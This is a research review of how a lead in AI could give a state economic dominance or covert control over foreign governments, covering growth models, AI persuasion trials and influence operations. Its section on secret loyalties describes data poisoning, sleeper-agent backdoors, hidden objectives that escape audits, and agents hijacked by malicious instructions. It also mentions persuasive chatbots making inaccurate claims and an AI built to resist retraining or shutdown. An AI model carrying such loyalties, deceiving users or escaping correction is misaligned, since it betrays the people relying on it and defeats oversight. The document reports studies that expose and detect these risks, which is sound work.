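The follower in this example stays 50 years behind the leader. It reaches an output of 2, where the leader began, in year 50, and would then repeat the leader's growth. The gap in output widens because growth accelerates, so a 50-year lead covers more and more of it. This matters for AI, where Chinese companies trail American ones by months. If a rival's economy followed the leader's path six months behind, and output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be only about 1.4 times as large as the rival's. For the leader to produce 99 percent of their combined output, its output would have to double roughly every four weeks.

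Davidson thinks an economy near the limits of technology could double within weeks. For the period just after AGI, he estimated that physical capital would double in about a year, though he now thinks a faster pace is more plausible. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### What the leader would need

Davidson then considers four objections, and most of them add a condition that the leader has to meet.

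The simplest model is based on trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so a bigger trading bloc outgrows a smaller one, even if the smaller one contains the largest country. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, the other 75 percent would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

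Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A share of 25 percent can't rise eightfold, so the calculation requires American output to grow eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain must also have started with less than an eighth of world output, and a small share is easier to multiply than a large one. China might pass 50 percent too if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

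No country is self-sufficient, however. To make advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print them. So a leader that stopped trading would have to accept lower output for a while. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves the leader's share of world output unchanged. If the leader's economy could double in weeks, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

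This reply assumes that each side loses the same share of its output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it and the rest of the world lost half, the two sides would end up level.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy discoveries the leader has to make for itself, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. He thinks the same happens in AI. A graph in OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any AI system that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

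To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Davidson expects those sales to be enormous, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they build, are then in Germany. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, the German companies may also keep most of the profit. Davidson wonders whether American companies could buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy anything, but he leaves both questions open.

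The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might never form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid part of its economy from breaking away. This seems right for a country, but less certain for an alliance whose members already suspect each other.

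He tentatively concludes that the leading country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

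Even then the lead might be temporary, because growth would stop at the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

### RAND's model

Davidson can't say how strong copying would be. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) treats its strength as an unknown number and examines which values would let a lead last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer contest it. A country that is far ahead but whose lead is shrinking doesn't have one.

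The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (T), in how widely they have deployed it (D) and in their computing hardware (H). There is also a gap in income (I), which depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so zero means that the two are level. Once any initial head start has faded, and with simplified letters, his equations are:

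- yearly change in T = a·T + β·(D or H, whichever is smaller)
- yearly change in D = b·D + ρ·T − τ·(D − H, if D is larger than H)
- yearly change in H = c·H + μ·I

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. If a is −0.2, copying closes about a fifth of the technology gap each year. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it, and the gap widens. The other letters describe how the gaps affect each other. Deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology is easier to deploy (ρ), income pays for hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware slows deployment (τ).

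A lead can therefore feed on itself in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion:** a is positive, so the technology gap widens without help from anything else.
- **Development flywheel:** deployment improves the technology, which leads to more deployment. When hardware is plentiful and a and b are both negative, the gaps close if a·b is greater than β·ρ and widen if it is smaller. With a and b at −0.2, a·b is 0.04. The gaps close if β and ρ are both 0.1, and widen if both are 0.3.
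- **Hardware moat:** the leader spends its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford. When hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, the gaps widen if β·μ is greater than a·(c + μ).

The hardware moat probably requires a great deal of spending. If a and c are both −0.2 and β is 0.9, near the top of Sytsma's range, the gaps start to widen when μ passes about 0.036. On his scale, that means spending an extra 3 or 4 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. He estimates current worldwide cloud spending at a few tenths of a percent of GDP.

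### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months for the leader. He focused mainly on runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two countries started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

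About 51 percent of the runs reached the hundredfold gap. In another 28 percent the lead was growing, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years. In the remaining 21 percent the two sides converged. A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common. It occurred in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow-moving capital, and in 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start and fast-moving capital. But the head start barely affected how many runs converged.

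Sytsma drew a, the parameter for self-reinforcing AI progress, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. More than 60 percent of that range is positive, and in his equations a positive value always makes the lead grow. Most of the runs therefore assume an intelligence explosion from the start, so the 51 percent figure is not the chance that AGI leads to dominance.

The results depend heavily on that assumption. Around 2,500 runs would have had a positive value, and 1,942 of them, nearly four in five, reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, about one in 20. Someone who put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 10 percent would get about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap from the same model.

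Sytsma's upper limit for a is also partly a guess. He starts from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automating AI research would make progress three to six times as fast. He then assumes that half of this matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. Some research on past progress supports the half, but none supports the quarter. That matters a great deal, because if nothing survived copying, the gap would not explode however fast the leader's AI improved. So far Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones, which does not look like a runaway technology gap, but AI has not yet taken over AI research.

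Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through certification rules and limits on government purchases. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each policy. The times are medians from a shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

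| Cause of the hundredfold gap | Runs | Time to reach it | Avoided by denial | Avoided by containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 1,942 | about 10 years | 12% | 1% |
| Hardware moat or development flywheel | 82 | about 14.5 years | 93% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps against an intelligence explosion, but even strong denial that began well before the fivefold gap prevented the hundredfold gap only about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. That fits the intelligence explosion better than the slower cases. In the slower cases, strong denial worked almost as well when it started somewhat later, and denial that started at the fivefold gap succeeded 93 percent of the time if it was strong but only 30 percent if it was weak.

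A follower also can't deny the leader chips and machinery unless the leader still buys them from the follower or its allies. China would be in this position if it led in AI but still needed foreign chipmaking equipment. A cutoff would do little harm to a leader that had already replaced its foreign suppliers.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma's most important assumption is that AGI can replace human labour completely. A country with enough AGI then never runs short of labour, and more AI always means proportionally more output. If some jobs still needed people, each addition of AI would raise output by less, because those jobs would limit production. In a version where AI replaces people only partly, Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but its size and timing would change.

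Sytsma also holds the strength of copying constant however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. He acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would keep widening, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large but finite gap. The model has only two blocs, so the follower can't find new allies. It also leaves out war and assumes that AGI does what its operators want.

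In the shorter article, Sytsma suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. This is the part of his work most relevant to an authoritarian state that is behind at the frontier, but his simulations don't test it, because the leader in them never starts behind in technology, deployment or hardware. Of the runs that produced a hundredfold gap, only about 4 percent came from routes that don't need an intelligence explosion. And if Ding is right that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy, a Chinese advantage in deployment would be surprising.

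### Three outcomes and the Vassal's Wager

Davidson and Sytsma both set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, puts that possibility at the centre. They assume recursive self-improvement, so that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Without an international agreement, they expect the superpowers to race for superintelligence with heavy state support, and the race to end in one of three ways:

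- One country gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- Humans lose control of the AI, which leads to their extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, and a major war follows.

They think war is likely if AI progress is predictable or easy for rivals to observe, because the side that is behind can then see that it will lose everything unless it acts. If progress is hidden, the race is more likely to continue until someone wins it or loses control.

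The list looks complete only because Amadori and colleagues assume that the leader's advantage can only grow (in Sytsma's terms, that a is positive). This assumption rules out a stable ending in which two countries both have advanced AI and neither dominates. They accept that the future is much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research, and they analyse that case in less detail.

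*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes that a race is inevitable. It uses game theory to show that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a superpower's own interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. In this model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The papers reach different results because they make different assumptions about what each side stands to gain or lose, which nobody has measured.

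Amadori and colleagues are especially pessimistic about middle powers, countries too small to compete in the race and too weak to stop it. Such a country might ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron gets superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the middle power has given up its autonomy and has no recourse if the patron later violates its sovereignty.

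This route to government capture needs no invasion or secret operation at the start. A government chooses a protector for understandable reasons, and years later the protector can dictate to it. But that choice only puts the protector in a position to take control. Countries have long relied on stronger allies without those allies choosing their governments, and whether this protector would behave differently depends on its aims.

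A follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, instead proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow interviewed by Reed, would rather allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years.

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* recommends bargaining instead. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and similar countries would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment in return for access to its best AI, and be ready to turn to China if the United States refused. Later they would demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush them. The article admits that this might be impossible to guarantee. For the guarantee to hold, the United States would have to be unable to retrain, replace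 or switch off the AI, which would mean giving a machine permanent military and political power.

### From wealth to control

None of these models shows that a dominant economy would control foreign governments. Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the ability to compel others by force, and that its political effects depend on institutions, deterrence and choices that he doesn't model. Davidson describes a country that outgrows the rest of the world while leaving other countries alone.

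Great wealth would still make conquest easier. A country with 100 times its rival's income could pay for missile defences even if they cost ten times as much as the missiles. But the rival would have years to see this coming, and it would still have its nuclear weapons during that time.

Wealth alone might not be enough to control a determined government. The 99-to-1 ratio in Davidson's scenario is roughly a tenth of the advantage that the United States and South Korea have over North Korea, which still defies them. A country whose hospitals, banks and army ran on a foreign power's AI would be easier to coerce. Leicht worries that the dominant power might want such a country's land, a military base or a natural resource, and that the country would have no economic leverage to refuse. Those are serious demands, but giving up a base is a smaller loss of control than having a foreign state choose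 the country's leaders.

### Does the leader have to be authoritarian?

None of these mechanisms requires the leading state to be authoritarian. Sytsma's equations have no term for the type of government. The bloc Davidson considers most likely is led by a democracy. In its article on middle powers, Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which may leave the United States with 99 percent of world output. The Vassal's Wager involves the same bet whether the patron is the United States or China.

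The type of government could still affect how well the mechanisms work. Blocking copies is the clearest example. Davidson thinks competition between American companies would spread their technology abroad, and that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. Blocking copies would be easier for a government that can order companies to stop selling and can't be voted out. An authoritarian state might also find it easier to spend several percent of GDP on hardware for years. Another of Davidson's scenarios begins with a coup, after which a small group uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

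Other conditions favour the democracies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, while China would have to gain much of its share through AI. Chinese companies have also given away many of the best open-weight models, which a state trying to outgrow the rest of the world should not allow, although Beijing could change that.

A democracy that leads the AI race might also cease to be one before it wins. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to superintelligence would itself undermine liberal democracy by concentrating so much power. Forethought's article on middle powers raises the same worry. It favors a world with several strong democracies, partly because a failure of the American political system would otherwise be a failure for everyone.

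Type of government probably matters most after one country has become dominant, a stage the economic models don't cover. Forethought's author thinks the United States would lose little by giving up the option of seizing other countries, since doing so isn't an important American goal. That is a judgement about American intentions. Claiming that China would be different requires evidence about Chinese intentions, which growth models can't provide.

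## Experiments on AI persuasion and on hidden loyalties in AI systems

A state might also gain control of a foreign government covertly, by changing what voters and officials believe or by corrupting the AI systems that the government relies on. Researchers have tested single steps of both routes, such as how far one conversation shifts an opinion or whether auditors can find a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, but no experiment has tested the capture of a government.

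### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial so far, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one side, then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved almost 12 points towards the side it argued for. The researchers estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.

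The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. In the most persuasive settings, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

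Amodei expects AI assistants to become very persuasive partly because they will get to know their users. In this trial, information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is only weak evidence against his view, because the trial used a few facts about each participant, while an assistant could learn about its user through years of daily conversation.

A lead in AI also gave only a limited advantage in persuasion. Training with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. So a state with little compute could run fairly persuasive chatbots, and a large lead in compute would not guarantee much better ones.

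### Elections and expert opponents

People may hold on to a preferred candidate more firmly than to an opinion about policy. A study in *Nature*, described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), tested this before three national elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100.

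Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in the American experiment the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only 1.5 points. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

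David Rand, a senior author on both this study and the British one, called the American result "not a huge effect" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The largest shift came in a smaller experiment, in which 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a foreign state would have more success persuading voters on an obscure question, such as a port lease, than in a presidential election they have been arguing about for a year.

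Hackenburg's group then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June 2026 and later revised, reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

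AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers and 5.6 points over the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters then practised against the same AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

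When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. AI's advantage in these trials therefore seems to come from fitting more claims into the same conversation, rather than from a special skill at manipulation. Nobody in the study spoke aloud, so it doesn't show whether AI would have the same advantage in a speech or a meeting.

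Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

### Getting people to act

A foreign state gains little from changing people's opinions unless they act on them. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

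Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could persuade people to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and give their real name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 13 and 20 percentage points.

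Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions more than any other approach but added the fewest petition signatures. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Current AI may therefore be more useful to a foreign state for mobilising existing sympathisers than for creating new ones. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so these results are little evidence of whether AI could get people to join an illegal strike or help to overthrow a government.

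### Why these effects don't translate directly into votes

The participants in these trials were mostly paid, and they had agreed to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that voters have to receive a message before it can persuade them, and that most experiments skip this step. They estimated that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few people want to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot.

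In an earlier study, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive. It tested seven newer American models in experiments with 19,145 people. On a question about college fees for illegal immigrants, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of up to a minute. Some of that difference may come from the extra time people spent in the conversation. Even if AI is more persuasive, whoever uses it still has to get people to listen.

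According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. These rates allow a rough estimate of the effect on an election. Suppose a foreign state somehow got 5 percent of all voters to have one such conversation, every change went in the direction it wanted, and a third of the changes lasted until election day. At the American rate, about seven voters in 10,000 would switch. Each switch from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. At the Canadian and Polish rate, it would move by about a third of a point.

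That could decide a very close election, but it would not let a foreign state choose governments at will. To control the government, the state would also need the winner to do what it wanted after taking office. The calculation leaves out rival messages, because each participant in these trials heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign, opponents, journalists and friends would argue for the other side, and the opponents could use AI too.

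The effects also fade:

| Source | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Immigration policy, United States | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political issues, Britain | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Vargiu and Nai, on the *Nature* study | Presidential candidates, United States | 1 month | about a third |
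| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political issues, Britain | 10 months (median) | 14% |

At the ten-month follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A state trying to swing one election could avoid most of this decay by waiting until the last week of the campaign to persuade voters. Lasting control is harder, because the state would have to keep persuading people for years. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but these trials did not test that.

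The experiments are even weaker evidence about officials. The participants were members of the public with little at stake in the issue, whereas a defence minister has advisers, classified information and colleagues who will object. Knowledge doesn't make people immune to persuasion, though. In the 2026 trials, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more.

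A foreign state that controlled a popular AI assistant would already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds and controls these systems could decide which positions they argue for. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of a widely used assistant could exploit people's reliance on it for mass persuasion. To do this, a foreign state would have to gain control of the assistant and keep anyone from noticing.

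### Secret loyalties

The same method could be used on a government's own AI systems. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes AI systems with a "secret loyalty", meaning that they appear to serve their official users but covertly work for someone else. An army might test such a system, find nothing wrong and give it control of drones or communications. At a critical moment, the system would help whoever had planted the loyalty. It could also replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have usually needed. If AI systems with a secret loyalty built their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

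The report is mainly about insiders with legitimate access to the systems, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A foreign state usually lacks that access, so it would have to sell or give the target a corrupted model, slip material into the training data for someone else's model, or recruit or hack people at the company that trains the model. A state that was behind in AI could in principle use either of the last two options to corrupt the leading state's best system, which makes this one of the few routes to government capture that do not require a lead in AI.

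Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, whether the model was small or about 20 times larger. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. But even the largest model tested was much smaller than a frontier model, and the hidden behaviour was only to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A useful loyalty is far more complicated, because the AI would have to recognise whose interests to serve, judge when to act, and behave normally the rest of the time.

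The loyalty would then have to survive further training and inspection. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models hidden behaviours and found that the standard safety training of the time often failed to remove them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, gives more encouraging results. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

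A government that rents a foreign company's model over the internet is in much the same position as the fourth team. If the model were open-weight, the government could inspect its internals, but it would usually still lack the training data.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, comes closer to the threat discussed here. It is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked. The researchers built an AI investigator to uncover these behaviours. Its success varied greatly with how the models were trained, and those trained more thoroughly in concealment were harder to catch. So auditors can find some planted loyalties, but a clean audit does not prove that a model has none.

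These experiments could overstate the threat, because the people hiding the behaviour had complete control over the model, which a foreign spy would rarely have. They could also understate it, because the auditors in the team exercise knew there was something to find, whereas a government would be looking for a loyalty that probably isn't there.

A foreign state would also need the corrupted system to be used for important work. A secretly loyal model would be of almost no use to it answering questions about parking permits, but could mislead ministers if it summarised intelligence for them, or help to overthrow them if it commanded weapons or controlled police communications. As long as humans approve the important decisions and different offices use AI from different suppliers, a single corrupted model has limited power. Governments also replace their models often, so the loyalty would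 have to reach each new version. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, found that a model can pass on a trait through training data that appears unrelated to the trait, but not to a model built on a different base model. That would make it hard for a loyalty to spread this way between different suppliers' models.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

The US government's CAISI found that models from DeepSeek repeated inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives four times as often as American models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The security news site iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, that the slant appeared in both English and Chinese, and that the results were preliminary.

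A fourfold ratio does not show how common the slant is, since it could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or 80 percent against 20 percent. The tester, CAISI, was also not neutral. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that CAISI's report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", and that President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of whether they follow state narratives. But other researchers can check the finding, because anyone can ask a DeepSeek model about Chinese history.

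The slant could be a deliberate attempt to influence foreigners, or it could be left over from censorship at home. Chinese rules require AI services for the public to uphold the state's "core socialist values", so a company would have to train its models this way even if it had no foreign customers. A later test by CAISI supports the second explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company trying to shape foreign opinion would have little reason to censor its model mainly in Chinese. DeepSeek's slant in English is harder to interpret because it fits either explanation.

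A secret loyalty would instead change the model's behaviour depending on who was using it or why. The closest finding to this comes from CrowdStrike, an American security software company. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the request mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive. The model normally produced such flaws in 19 percent of cases, but this rose to 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

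If other researchers confirm this finding, it would matter to anyone in Tibet who relied on the code. But CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek did this on purpose. It suggested that training a model to follow the party line might, as a side effect, have made it behave worse when those subjects came up. A saboteur would also probably want a more reliable effect than a rise from 19 to 27 percent, and a less conspicuous trigger than the word "Tibet".

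CAISI's security results may matter more to a government choosing a model. In simulations, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over users' passwords. An attacker could exploit this weakness without planting anything in the model. But it gives Beijing no special access, since any intelligence service or criminal gang could use it too, including against users in China.

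## Influence operations and elections

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign by a state to change opinion or votes in another country, and many now use AI. Unlike a persuasion trial, an operation has to find its own audience, and most of those that researchers have caught reached few people.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what people ask ChatGPT to do and can then search the internet for the results. It can't see what the same people do with other companies' models.

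### What OpenAI has caught

OpenAI grades most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it. A category 1 campaign stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. In category 4, mainstream news outlets have carried the campaign's material. A category 6 campaign provokes a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

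The table lists six cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and three later reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

| Campaign and likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
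|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about American data centres and tariffs (China) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank (Russia) | Posts promoting its website | Few views per post | 3, low end |
| Rybar, a propaganda network (Russia) | Posts in several languages | Over 150,000 views for one post | 3, top end |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin", an invented scholar (Russia) | Articles on African politics | Published by African news sites | 4, low end |
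| Seven invented journalists (Iran) | Editing and pitching articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Social Research Center, a fake think tank (Russia) | Internal reports | Politicians in several countries commented | 5 |

In October 2025 someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included fake emails from foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found posts that matched the report. None of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that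 platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably missed some of the activity.

The same user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, most of them meant to silence the CCP's critics. In one case, the operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for a living dissident. This is cross-border repression rather than an attempt to control a foreign government.

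OpenAI has its own interests here, because it needs many data centres and its June report links China to posts that blame them for higher electricity bills. But OpenAI also says that the posts reached hardly anyone and that the debate they tried to exploit is legitimate, which a company trying to discredit its critics might have left out.

The Rybar case comes close to an experiment on how much AI helps influence operations. One user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for a post from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for one from an account with more than 600,000 followers. With AI, the posts took almost no effort to write, but their reach seemed to depend mainly on how many followers the account already had.

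The Social Research Center reached further than any other operation OpenAI has disrupted, and it relied heavily on human work. Its operators hired people in Latin America who interviewed real experts and wrote reports and who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation but also seemed to target domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operation fed public tensions between Ukraine and Poland.

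The operators also inflated their record. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. Their bosses in Russia, and anyone who relies on leaked documents, may therefore overestimate what such campaigns achieve.

It is often unclear whether a state is behind an influence operation. OpenAI could not establish who ran one Iranian operation, but thought it looked like the work of a company for hire, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

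### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that publicly offers to gather data and analyse public opinion for Chinese companies and the government. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a large collection of GoLaxy's internal documents. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson revealed the documents that August, and Vanderbilt later put them online.

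The documents describe GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which collects data about social media users, builds profiles of them and targets them individually with AI-written propaganda. The company privately claimed that it could use the system to reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government, according to a *New York Times* report copied in the AI Incident Database. Defense One (2025) says that GoLaxy ran campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that the documents indicate it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, but there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

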